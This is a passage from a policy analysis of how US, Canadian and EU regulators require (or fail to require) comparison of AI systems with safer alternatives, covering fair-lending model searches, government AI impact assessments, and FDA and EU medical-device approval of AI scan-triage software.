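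The interviewees said they searched mainly because of regulators' regular examinations, and much less because of lawsuits. An examiner does not license a lending model, but can ask to see the records of a search. A reviewer without a veto can therefore have considerable influence if it returns regularly and is backed by enforcement powers. Relman Colfax had neither advantage once the agreement ended.

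### New York's rule for insurers

New York has a written duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives. On 11 July 2024, its Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which covers the use of AI and outside consumer data to decide who gets insurance and at what price. The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) describes a mandatory three-step assessment that insurers must document.

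An insurer first checks whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer must identify a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the effect. Even with such a reason, it must search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs. If it finds one, it should change the system and repeat the assessment.

The insurer therefore has to look for alternatives even if no one proposes one. The word "reasonably" also makes it hard to reject an alternative for a tiny loss of accuracy, which Upstart's method could do. But the circular does not specify how many versions the insurer must try or how large a loss is acceptable, so the dispute over Model 2 could arise again under the circular.

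The New York State Department of Financial Services' circular on insurers' use of AI does not create a licence. Insurers carry out the assessment themselves, as organisations do under European data protection law. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence and External Data* (2024) explains that the department issued the circular as guidance that signals its enforcement priorities.

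### The law in late 2026

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability, the legal basis for these searches. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. In November the CFPB, which had earlier urged lenders to search for alternatives, proposed removing it from the agency's rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), but the CFPB published the final rule essentially as proposed on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July.

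The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. KPMG (2026) explains that the CFPB concluded this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action. Courts have consistently read the Act to cover effects, according to Black, Bogen and colleagues, and an agency's rule cannot change what a statute means. Since the end of the *Chevron* doctrine, judges also no longer have to defer to the CFPB's reading.

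Four organisations sued the CFPB in May 2026 (National Fair Housing Alliance, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al*, 2026). One of them, the consulting firm BLDS, had worked on the Upstart monitorship. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts that the losing side will appeal and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

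For now, a lender that offers personal loans has much less reason to fear federal action if it never looks for an alternative. Mortgages are different, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. States can also enforce their own laws. Laufer and colleagues list New Jersey's January 2025 guidance on algorithmic discrimination among the statements in which officials tell firms to search for alternatives. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over claims that included the disparate impact of its AI model. A national lender may therefore continue its searches to satisfy a few states, but federal examiners are likely to stop asking about disparate impact in many of the examinations that prompted those searches.

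### Retraining the hospital's discharge system

An approval body could use the monitor's method on the hospital's discharge system if it suspected that the system sends older patients home too early more often than younger ones. With the developer's data and enough computing power, the body could produce hundreds of alternatives itself, instead of waiting for an objector's expert as happened at Storm King. It would need the power to demand that data, because without it the body would not learn which alternatives were possible. It would also need the power to refuse approval, because Relman Colfax had the data and found Model 2 but could not make Upstart use it.

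Serious errors at the hospital are much rarer than refused loans, however, so chance can easily mislead the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer trains 200 versions, each with a true rate of 40 serious errors per 100,000 cases. If it tests each version on a different set of 100,000 discharges, the luckiest will typically show only about 24 errors and seem much safer, although it is no better than the rest. The reviewer should therefore test the winner again on 100,000 new cases, where it would probably make about 40 errors.

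Retraining also changes only the software. A reviewer could test all 200 versions and still miss the design that makes 15 errors, in which a clinician confirms each discharge.

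## Government AI: impact assessments that ask about alternatives

Relman Colfax could look for a better lending model because it had Upstart's data. An office that approves a government's own AI usually has much less information, often just a form filled out by the team that wants the system. In the United States and Canada, that form has included a question about alternatives. But neither government has clearly told its reviewers to refuse a system when a better alternative exists, so any duty to consider alternatives is procedural at most.

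### "Alternative strategies" in the 2024 memorandum

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how US federal agencies run their programmes. Memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by OMB director Shalanda Young (2024), required agencies to complete an impact assessment before using AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. The memorandum covered systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision, but not national security systems.

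In the assessment, an agency had to document the AI's purpose and expected benefit, using "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". Metrics could include lower costs, shorter waits or less risk to life. The comparison with other options appeared only in the sentence about benefits that an agency could not quantify, where the analysis "should demonstrate that AI is better suited to accomplish the relevant task" than "alternative strategies".

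Read literally, this let an agency with good metrics skip the comparison. Suppose an AI phone service cuts a tax office's average wait from 40 minutes to 25, while hiring more staff would have cut it to 15. The office could report the 15-minute reduction without mentioning the hiring option. The drafters may have assumed that an agency with metrics would compare its options anyway, but they did not say so. They also wrote "should" rather than "must" and did not define what counts as an alternative strategy. The phrase is broad enough to cover extra staff, simpler software or a safer version of the same AI. An agency did not have to list the options it had considered.

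Under a stricter test elsewhere in the memorandum, the agency should not use the AI if the expected benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. That test compared using the AI with not using it, so a system with large benefits and moderate risks would pass even if another design offered the same benefits with hardly any risk.

### "Existing agency processes" in the 2025 memorandum

In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced these rules with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). The new memorandum keeps the impact assessment for "high-impact" AI but no longer mentions alternative strategies.

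| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator for the expected benefit | "Alternative strategies", if the agency could not quantify the benefit | "Existing agency processes" |
| No-action alternative | The agency should not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | The agency documents the impacts of "using or not using AI" |
| Independent reviewer's task | Ensure that the system works and that its benefits outweigh its risks | Identify concerns and gaps |
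| Signature accepting the risk | Not part of the assessment | Required |

OMB replaced an open comparison with a narrower one between the AI and the existing process. The new wording is firmer in one respect, because it covers benefits whether or not an agency can measure them. The tax office would have to compare the AI with its current phone service and summarise the costs and savings. But it would not have to consider hiring staff, and almost any AI would look like an improvement on a badly run phone service.

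Under the 2025 memorandum, agency policies should also favour AI models that need less data and computing power and are easier to explain, "where possible". An agency that took this seriously would compare a simple model with a complex one before choosing. But OMB put this preference in its general instructions on agency policy, not in the list of what an impact assessment must cover, so a reviewer need not ask about it.

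Weaker opt-out rules also make alternatives harder to study. Under the 2024 rules, agencies had to let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions that affected their rights. An agency that offers an opt-out has to keep a process running without the AI, and that process produces figures to compare with the AI's. The 2025 minimum practices mention opting out only for pilots, and only "when possible". Small pilots are otherwise exempt from the practices if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. Running two designs side by side probably costs least during a pilot, but OMB does not require agencies to do so.

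The timing of the comparison is also unclear. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and vendors struggle to tell at what stage of a purchase the risk and impact assessments should take place. It later described the newer rules as more flexible and more agency-driven. Both memoranda require the assessment before the agency uses the AI, but the agency may have signed the contract long before then, and choosing an alternative at that point would mean paying twice.

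### Who reviews, who signs and who can waive the rules

Under both memoranda, someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Under the 2024 memorandum, the reviewer could be the Chief AI Officer, an AI oversight board or another office with testing duties. The agency had to build the review into its release process, so a negative finding could in principle delay a system's release.

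The reviewer now has less influence. Under the 2025 rules, the agency attaches the reviewer's comments to the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see them before signing but may sign despite any objections. The Executive Office of the President tells agencies to delegate such decisions to "the lowest appropriate level", which speeds them up but may leave them with a manager who badly needs the system. The signature still has some value because it identifies one person who accepted the risk after reading the objections.

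Within an agency, only the Chief AI Officer can waive minimum practices for a particular system, including the impact assessment. The officer must find in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, but OMB does not have to approve it. The agency must also publish a summary and confirm each year that the waiver is still justified.

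The officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. This was also true in 2024, when the officer's duties included promoting the benefits of AI to the public. A person with both jobs is not well placed to insist on an option without AI.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has asked about alternatives more directly. Its Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees government administration, has a directive on systems that make or support decisions about people and businesses. A department must complete a questionnaire and publish the results before putting such a system into use.

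The question on alternatives came out of the *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which noted that departments did not always have a clear need for AI and were drawn to automation partly because it was popular. In 2019–20 about 80 per cent of federal institutions were exploring AI, and nobody required them to explain why. The reviewers considered a separate rule on justification but preferred questions for project leaders to "reflect on and address", because general criteria would be hard to define and apply consistently. They also expected the published answers to be useful to the public and to courts reviewing a decision.

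*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the current wording, which requires departments to state whether they considered "alternative non-automated processes" and, if so, why they preferred automation. The question does not cover other AI designs, although departments must separately explain why they chose their model. Another question concerns what would happen without the system. The listed answers are that the department could not deliver the service at all, or not on time, or that the service would cost too much, be of lower quality or miss its targets. A department that expects the service to continue much as before must choose "Other".

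The 2025 version also has a better set of questions, about the service's current performance and how the system will change it. Answering them requires a baseline, which makes exaggerated claims easier to spot.

### What the answer does to the score

The questionnaire produces a score that determines which safeguards apply. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the 65 questions on risk are worth up to 169 points and the 41 on mitigation up to 75. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels.

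The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no approval to operate systems at Levels I and II. At Level III, the deputy head, the department's most senior official, had to approve the system, and at Level IV, the Treasury Board had to. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

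In the published results described below, answering "yes" to the question on alternatives added no points to the risk score. A "no" could raise the score, but all the questions about the project are together worth at most 22 of the 169 points. No answer leads to refusal. A higher score requires more safeguards and a more senior approver, who can approve the system without asking what the alternatives were.

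The instructions also require a department that does not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, which favours the system. Under EU chemicals law, by contrast, doubt about alternatives led to refusal.

The directive has a fixed rule for one important alternative, having a person make the final decision. This is required at Levels III and IV, while at Levels I and II the system may decide alone. If the directive applied to the hospital in the first example, the choice between its two designs could depend on the score. Suppose the unattended discharge system has 90 risk points, or 53 per cent of the maximum. That puts it at Level III, so a clinician would have to confirm each discharge. If the hospital also earns 60 of the 75 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which puts the system at Level II and allows it to discharge patients by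 itself.

The hospital could earn many of those points for consultations, audit trails and privacy measures. These are useful, but they do not stop a patient from going home too early, whereas a clinician might. A fixed rule saves the reviewer from comparing designs, but here it can exclude the safer design for reasons that have little to do with patient safety.

### Two completed questionnaires

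Critics of impact assessments say that departments treat them as box-ticking, and completed forms offer some evidence of this. Canada's employment department used a machine learning model to reduce a backlog of benefit recalculations, about 300,000 a year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the department can close the claims for which it predicts no change.

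In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, Employment and Social Development Canada answers "yes" to whether it had considered non-automated processes, but names none. It explains its preference for automation with a paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. It gives the same paragraph in answer to five other questions, including why the effect on people's rights would be small.

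A reviewer could have asked about hiring temporary staff, or about using the model only to decide which claims officers handle first, without closing any. The second option matters because the model makes errors. According to the department, it "accurately identifies claims with no change in benefits at a rate of 90%". If this means one in ten of the closed claims should have changed, closing 100,000 would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. If it means the model finds 90 per cent of the claims that need no change, the figure does not show how many people lose money. The department planned random manual checks, and it recalculates a claim if the person asks. But the form put the system at Level I, where it needed no approval or outside review.

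The immigration department did somewhat better. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools that sort work permit applications and can automatically find an applicant eligible in routine cases. The department also answered "yes" to the question about alternatives, and cited an analysis of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, which found that automation would bring greater gains in speed and efficiency. The form does not name the alternatives or give figures. It mentions the analysis only for graduates' permits, although one of the tools handles other extensions.

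The design of these tools is more reassuring than the answer about alternatives. They cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and an officer makes the final decision on every application, which is much safer than full automation. The department must have chosen this restriction, but the questionnaire had no question about which other designs the department had rejected, so the public cannot learn from the comparison.

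Two forms are a small sample, and both departments may have done more work than they described. But other evidence suggests that some departments treated the assessment as paperwork. The *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that some had published their assessments only after the system was running. The officials in charge call the questionnaire a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), and have revised it several times.

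*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, a 2008 study by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, suggests that the same assessment requirement can produce a real analysis or a formality, depending on who is responsible for it. Bamberger and Mulligan compared how the US Department of Homeland Security and the State Department assessed the privacy risks of radio chips in travel documents. Both were subject to the same statute, but Homeland Security did a much fuller analysis. Bamberger and Mulligan gave much of the credit to its privacy office, which had expert staff and some independence.

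### Voluntary questions from UNESCO and the US standards institute

Two widely used frameworks contain similar questions but are not binding. In 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published an ethical impact assessment, mainly for public bodies that buy AI. In it, the project team states whether it considered non-algorithmic options for the same goal and, if so, why it preferred AI. The assessment supports UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, under which governments should justify both the choice to use AI and the choice of method. Justifying the method is valuable because it covers alternative AI designs, which Canada's question on alternatives leaves out. But the recommendation is not a treaty, and the assessment is compulsory only where a government requires it.

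The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations that follow it consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" when they decide how to manage a system's risks. They also decide whether development or deployment should go ahead. In 2024, Young encouraged federal agencies to draw on the framework, but the 2025 minimum practices do not mention it.

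Of these instruments, only the OMB memoranda and the Canadian directive are binding, and they bind government bodies, not private developers. Because they are internal rules, a member of the public who thinks an agency ignored a better option would probably have to challenge the resulting decision under general administrative law, where the published assessment could serve as evidence.

### Proposals for a fuller comparison

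Several legal scholars have proposed stronger duties. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Sonia Katyal suggested a "human impact statement" for AI, modelled on the environmental impact statement. It would compare the proposal with each alternative in enough detail for a reader to judge their merits. Under such a rule, the employment department would have had to estimate the errors and costs of temporary staff and of a model that only sorts claims, instead of answering with a single "yes".

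Katyal wrote mainly about private companies, which would prepare these statements themselves. A detailed comparison does not oblige a company to choose the better design, just as an environmental statement does not oblige an American agency to do so. It also takes more work than ticking a box, so it makes sense to reserve it for systems that could do serious harm.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale's *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making some AI unlawful by default, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. To get a licence, the developer would have to show that the system is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its purposes and legal basis are legitimate. An empty answer would then count against the applicant. But none of these conditions expressly requires a comparison with alternative designs. A developer could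 show that its system is accurate and fair enough without mentioning a more accurate and fairer version. To require that comparison, the licensing body would need to add a condition or interpret "unfair" to include one.

Alessandro Mantelero's proposed rights assessment for the EU's AI Act deals with timing by raising the option of doing without AI at both the start and the end. The employment department knew little about its model's errors before training it. Once it had the 90 per cent figure, it could have reconsidered whether the model should close claims at all. Canada comes close to this, since departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. But the second round is meant to confirm that the answers match the system as built, not to reopen the choice.

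Mantelero's second question also goes beyond what the AI Act requires. The Act's list for these assessments covers the system's use, the people affected, the risks, human oversight and what to do if harm occurs, but does not mention alternatives.

### Whether anyone can refuse

Better questions do little to prevent box-ticking unless someone can refuse a system because of the answer. The French regulator only briefly compared the schools' face-recognition gates with badges, but it could have banned the gates after giving its opinion, and the region did not go ahead with them. The Canadian employment department answered a similar question even more briefly, and no official outside the project had to approve the answer.

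The reply goes slightly too far, because an official who knows that journalists, opponents and judges will read a published assessment may drop a poor design before anyone objects. A power to refuse is also of limited use without information. If the employment department's deputy head had been asked to approve the benefits model, they would have found no reason in the form to prefer another design.

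A hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs would have to follow the 2025 memorandum to use the unattended discharge system. If its clinicians now make 60 serious errors per 100,000 cases, the hospital could correctly report the system's rate of 40 as an improvement. It would not have to mention the confirmed version, because that version is not an existing process.

The independent reviewer could still reasonably call the missing confirmation a gap, because agencies must provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". The official responsible would read the comment but could sign without answering it. OMB could correct this with a small change that bars the official from signing until the hospital has supplied figures for any specific alternative the reviewer names. To make the duty substantive, OMB would also have to say how much better the alternative must be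 before the official has to refuse.

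## AI medical devices in the United States and the European Union

Government agencies mostly approve their own AI, but a company that sells AI to hospitals usually needs outside approval. One common product examines new scans and alerts a specialist when one looks urgent, so that a stroke patient does not wait behind routine cases. In the United States, the FDA compares such software with an older device that the applicant picks, which need not be the best one on the market. In the European Union, the manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible, and a private certifier checks that it has. The European rule comes closer to requiring the safer design, but it is unclear whether a certifier could refuse a product because a safer one exists.

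### The first product to flag urgent scans

US law sorts medical devices into three classes according to how much control they need. A new kind of device starts in class III, the strictest. The company then normally needs premarket approval and must prove independently that the device is safe and effective. The company can avoid this if the FDA finds the device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, or agrees to put it in a lower class.

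Viz.ai took the second route, De Novo classification, for ContaCT, which looks for a blocked large artery in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. It applied in September 2017, and the FDA put ContaCT in class II the following February. In *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the FDA set conditions for every product of this type. A company must test its software on enough patients from important groups and show that the software speeds up the right cases, for example by shortening the time until a clinician looks at a flagged scan. The labelling must also describe when the software may fail, such as on poor-quality images.

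The definition of the type also restricts the design. The software alerts clinicians but does not remove any scan from the queue, so somebody still reads the scan if the software misses a stroke. Viz.ai had built ContaCT this way. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for ContaCT* calls it a "notification-only" tool, and the FDA made that restriction part of the definition. A company that wanted its software to clear normal scans without a radiologist would probably need a new classification or premarket approval. The restriction keeps a person involved in each decision, as a clinician's confirmation does for hospital discharges, and the FDA applied it to every device of the type.

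### Equivalence to a device the applicant picks

Once ContaCT was in class II, other companies could seek clearance for their software by comparing it with ContaCT. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the device statute. The FDA's *510(k) Summary* for cmTriage, which sorts mammograms, names ContaCT as the "predicate", the older device used for comparison. *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains how the FDA evaluates these comparisons.

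1. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate.
2. If it also has the same technological characteristics, it is substantially equivalent.
3. If its technology differs significantly, it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company's data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A device with no suitable predicate goes into class III, so companies have a strong reason to find one.

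The 510(k) review is comparative, but the reviewer has little control over the comparator, called the predicate. The applicant proposes it, and the FDA decides whether it is valid. The predicate may be any device that was lawfully on sale before 28 May 1976, that the FDA has moved to a lower class, or that has passed a 510(k) review. The statute excludes only devices that the FDA has taken off the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded. When the new device's technology differs from the predicate's, the statute lets reviewers request only the minimum information needed to compare the two. A reviewer who knows of a better product therefore has no clear basis for demanding a comparison with it.

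The figures below are invented and describe three products that flag bleeding in the brain. Each examines the same 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a bleed. False alerts matter because they push other patients' scans down the list.

| | Missed bleeds | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Older product, chosen as predicate | 12 | 90 |
| New product | 11 | 90 |
| Best product on the market | 4 | 70 |

The new product passes because it misses one fewer bleed than its predicate. It also misses seven more than the best product, but the approval process doesn't require anyone to calculate that difference.

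The new device may be worse than its predicate in some respects. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) lets a company try to justify a smaller benefit if the risk is no higher, or a higher risk if the benefit is no smaller. One such trade may be reasonable, but a series of small losses can add up. If the first device missed 12 bleeds, and six companies in a row each compared their product with the one before and accepted one more missed bleed in return for fewer false alerts, the last product would miss 18.

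Regulators have good reasons not to insist on the best comparator. In its 1986 memorandum, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, the FDA warned that too narrow a view of equivalence would delay useful devices and disadvantage new manufacturers. A duty to match the market leader could also keep out cheaper products that small hospitals could afford. The lawyer Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, calls the equivalence route the right approach for most devices and reports that about 98 per cent of those needing review took it. But the FDA also recognised in its memorandum that too broad a view of equivalence would let devices with new risks onto the market.

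### Premarket approval and the humanitarian exemption

Alternatives receive more attention in premarket approval, the route for class III devices such as those that keep patients alive. FDA regulations require the applicant to describe existing alternative practices and procedures. FDA guidance on weighing benefits against risks in premarket approval and De Novo decisions also lists the availability of other treatments or diagnostics as a factor. Reviewers consider how well the existing options work, what risks they carry and whether they meet patients' needs. The 2018 guidance on substantial equivalence has a similar list of factors, including uncertainty, innovative technology and patients' tolerance of risk, but no heading for available alternatives.

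The availability of alternatives affects how much risk the FDA will accept. The Supreme Court explained in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the agency may approve a device with great risks if it offers great benefits in light of the available alternatives. A device with uncertain benefits is harder to get approved if a proven treatment exists. But the applicant doesn't have to beat that treatment, and the guidance is not binding, so the FDA has no duty to refuse the second-best device. This factor also applied to ContaCT as a De Novo product, but not to the later products that used it as their predicate. Alternatives therefore mattered most for the first product, when there were the fewest similar products to compare it with.

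The humanitarian exemption covers devices for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States. The FDA may grant it only if no comparable device is available, apart from others under the same exemption or still in trials. The company does not have to prove that the device works, but it must show that the device is safe and that its probable benefit outweighs the risk, considering the devices and treatments already available.

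Strokes are far too common for ContaCT to qualify for the exemption, but software that flagged a rare malformation in newborns might. The exemption would not be available if a rival's software for the same malformation had already passed an ordinary review. This makes it much like the "no suitable alternative" test for lead pigments, because patients do not need an unproven device when a properly tested one exists. A company that cannot use the exemption can still apply through an ordinary route with better evidence.

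### What the chains of older devices look like

The FDA had listed 1,614 AI devices by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None used generative AI. The real total is probably somewhat higher, because the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* leaves out devices until the agency has published their decision summaries. Of the devices listed in July 2025, 96 per cent had come through the 510(k) route, according to a calculation in FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

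*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the predicates of 98 AI products that help radiologists find, diagnose or prioritise disease. All 67 products that prioritise scans led back to ContaCT. The researchers found no mismatch of function in that group, although it includes products for different organs. Among the 25 products that help with diagnosis, some had predicates for very different conditions. The predicate for Transpara, which looks for breast cancer, was OsteoDetect, which looks for broken bones. Transpara then became the predicate for other breast products. A product that detects a collapsed lung also had a fracture detector as its predicate, and one that looks for heart disease on ultrasound had a breast ultrasound product.

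Such chains are lawful because the FDA defines intended use broadly, so a device for a different disease or group of patients can still have the same intended use. But comparing a breast product with a fracture detector gives little evidence of whether the breast product finds cancer as well as other breast products do. That evidence has to come from the breast product's own tests.

Chains can also lead back to devices without AI, as they did for more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021, according to *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023). The study also found that in radiology, the task often changed along the chain.

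Critics infer that a device's weaknesses pass to its successors. The Supreme Court expressed a similar concern in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), describing the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". These studies show how weaknesses could be inherited, but not that the newer products are worse. The 2023 study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself, which is limited reassurance because hardly anyone has looked for harm. The study *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives its main finding in its title. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that only 34 of those devices were linked to registered prospective trials.

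*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The typical predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, and 64.5 per cent of the predicates used AI themselves, so old predicates are not the main problem. But a chain of six such steps reaches back 13 years, and devices can still get gradually worse along it even if each predicate is recent. About 81 per cent of the devices with an identifiable predicate relied on just one, so a single poor choice of predicate could decide the comparison.

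Outsiders rarely point to a better product, partly because the public summaries often lack the figures needed to compare products. Almarie and colleagues also found that only 49 of the 168 summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of real cases the software catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves unflagged). Nobody can rank products without both figures, because a product can achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging every scan. The FDA may have more data in its files, but it cannot simply publish a company's confidential results.

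### The FDA's response

In 2018 the FDA announced that it wanted to push companies towards newer predicates. It considered publishing the names of devices that had relied on predicates more than ten years old, but dropped the focus on age after consulting the public. It explained in *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) that an old implant may have years of evidence that it is safe, while a recent software product is more likely to have modern security features. This sensible distinction suggests that a stricter rule for software alone might have worked.

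The 2023 document instead recommends that companies choose a predicate that passed well-established tests, has performed as expected in use, and has no unresolved safety problems or recalls caused by its design. If no such device exists, the company should explain how its own product avoids the predicate's known problems. These recommendations would discourage the worst choices without requiring the best one, and they would not change the legal test. Because most recalls are voluntary, a device recalled by its maker for a design fault can remain a lawful predicate.

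The document was a draft for comment and has made little progress. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it as "Under Construction", the heading for guidance that the FDA will develop as resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the guidance priorities the agency announced in October 2026 for the following year.

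In August 2026, the FDA raised a more radical idea in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Its press release (2026) describes a "competency assessment" modelled loosely on doctors' training. The software would first take benchmark tests, and clinical evidence would then have to confirm that it performs as intended. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor policy. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) says Congress would almost certainly have to change the law first.

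An assessment of this kind could stop software from inheriting the low standard of a weak predicate, because the software would have to meet a standard of its own. It would not necessarily make reviewers consider better alternatives, just as a medical board licenses every doctor who passes without asking whether a better one has applied. If the standard for brain bleeds allowed up to 12 misses, the new product in the table would pass, and the reviewer would still ignore the product that misses four. The benchmarks would at least give all products comparable scores, which hospitals could use when they buy.

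### Europe's order of preference

A European manufacturer may use clinical evidence from an equivalent device, but its own product must still meet the general safety requirements in Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Software that flags possible strokes informs treatment decisions, so it is in class IIa or higher, and a private certifier, known as a notified body, must assess it before it goes on sale.

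Annex I requires the manufacturer to reduce risks "as far as possible", which means as far as it can "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". The manufacturer must first eliminate or reduce risks through safe design and manufacture, then add protective measures, such as alarms, where appropriate for the risks that remain, and finally provide warnings and, where needed, training. It may not rely on instructions to address a problem that it could have eliminated through design.

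Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 scans are too blurred for the software to read, and five of those show a stroke. The manufacturer could warn hospitals not to rely on the software for blurred scans, but busy staff may not notice which scans are blurred. It could instead make the software check each image and send the unreadable ones straight to a specialist. The specialist would see the five strokes sooner but would also receive 95 unnecessary alerts. If the software normally sends 1,000 alerts, that is a modest increase, and under the order of preference the manufacturer should clearly choose the image check. If the check were so strict that it rejected 3,000 scans, the alerts would lose most of their value, and the manufacturer could reasonably choose a looser one. The FDA's conditions for this type of software expressly require the warning but do not mention an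 image check.

The definition of "as far as possible" does not mention cost. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, noted that the standard let manufacturers consider whether a measure was economically practicable, whereas the EU laws of the time, which also used the phrase "as far as possible", did not. In practice, a certifier can hardly ignore cost altogether, since almost any device could be made slightly safer at enormous expense. But under this wording, the extra $3 a case that the hospital would pay for a clinician's confirmation would be a weak excuse for omitting it.

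The Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider alternatives, though only briefly. Article 61 requires the manufacturer's clinical evaluation to consider "currently available alternative treatment options". Annex I requires weighing risks against benefits in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If radiologists already read every urgent scan within five minutes, software that cuts the wait to four minutes offers little benefit to weigh against its errors. The manufacturer must address this comparison, but need not show that its product is better than every alternative.

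### Hospitals that build their own software

Article 5(5) sets a stricter test for hospitals that make devices for their own patients. They can avoid certification if they meet several conditions, including having proper quality management and not passing the device to another organisation. They must also justify in their records that no equivalent device on the market can meet their patients' specific needs, or can do so "at the appropriate level of performance".

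A children's hospital could write its own stroke software if the products on sale had been tested only on adults. A general hospital that preferred its own program would find it harder to meet the condition, which concerns patients' needs and performance, so saving on licence fees is not enough. The hospital must justify its choice, as the applicant had to in the lead pigments case, but nobody checks the justification before the hospital uses the software on patients. National authorities can ask for the justification later, inspect the hospital and restrict the use of such devices.

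Under Article 5(5), the hospital has to compare its program only with products already on the market. Changes that would make the hospital's own program safer, such as adding an image check, fall under Annex I, which in-house devices must also meet. Because there is no outside reviewer, the protection from both provisions depends on the hospital's honesty and on later inspections.

### The AI Act and who checks compliance

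The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a certifier must assess the device. Systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and triaging emergency patients, are also high-risk. Software that a hospital makes for itself probably falls outside the device category, because no certifier assesses it. Separate rules cover the general-purpose model a product is built on, and a code of practice explains those rules in more detail.

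Article 9 repeats the order of preference in slightly different words. The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or adequate technical information, which limits the duty even though "technically feasible" sounds stricter than "reasonable". It also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, so the provider can argue that it has done enough.

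The provider must also record its main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs it made to comply. For the scan software, the developers should explain in this record why they set the alert threshold where they did, since a lower threshold catches more strokes but produces more false alerts. The Act does not expressly require a list of rejected designs, but a company can hardly explain a trade-off without describing what it gave up. This requirement goes further than Canada's questionnaire for government departments, although the public does not normally see the record.

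The person who reads that record depends on the kind of system.

| System | Who assesses compliance | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
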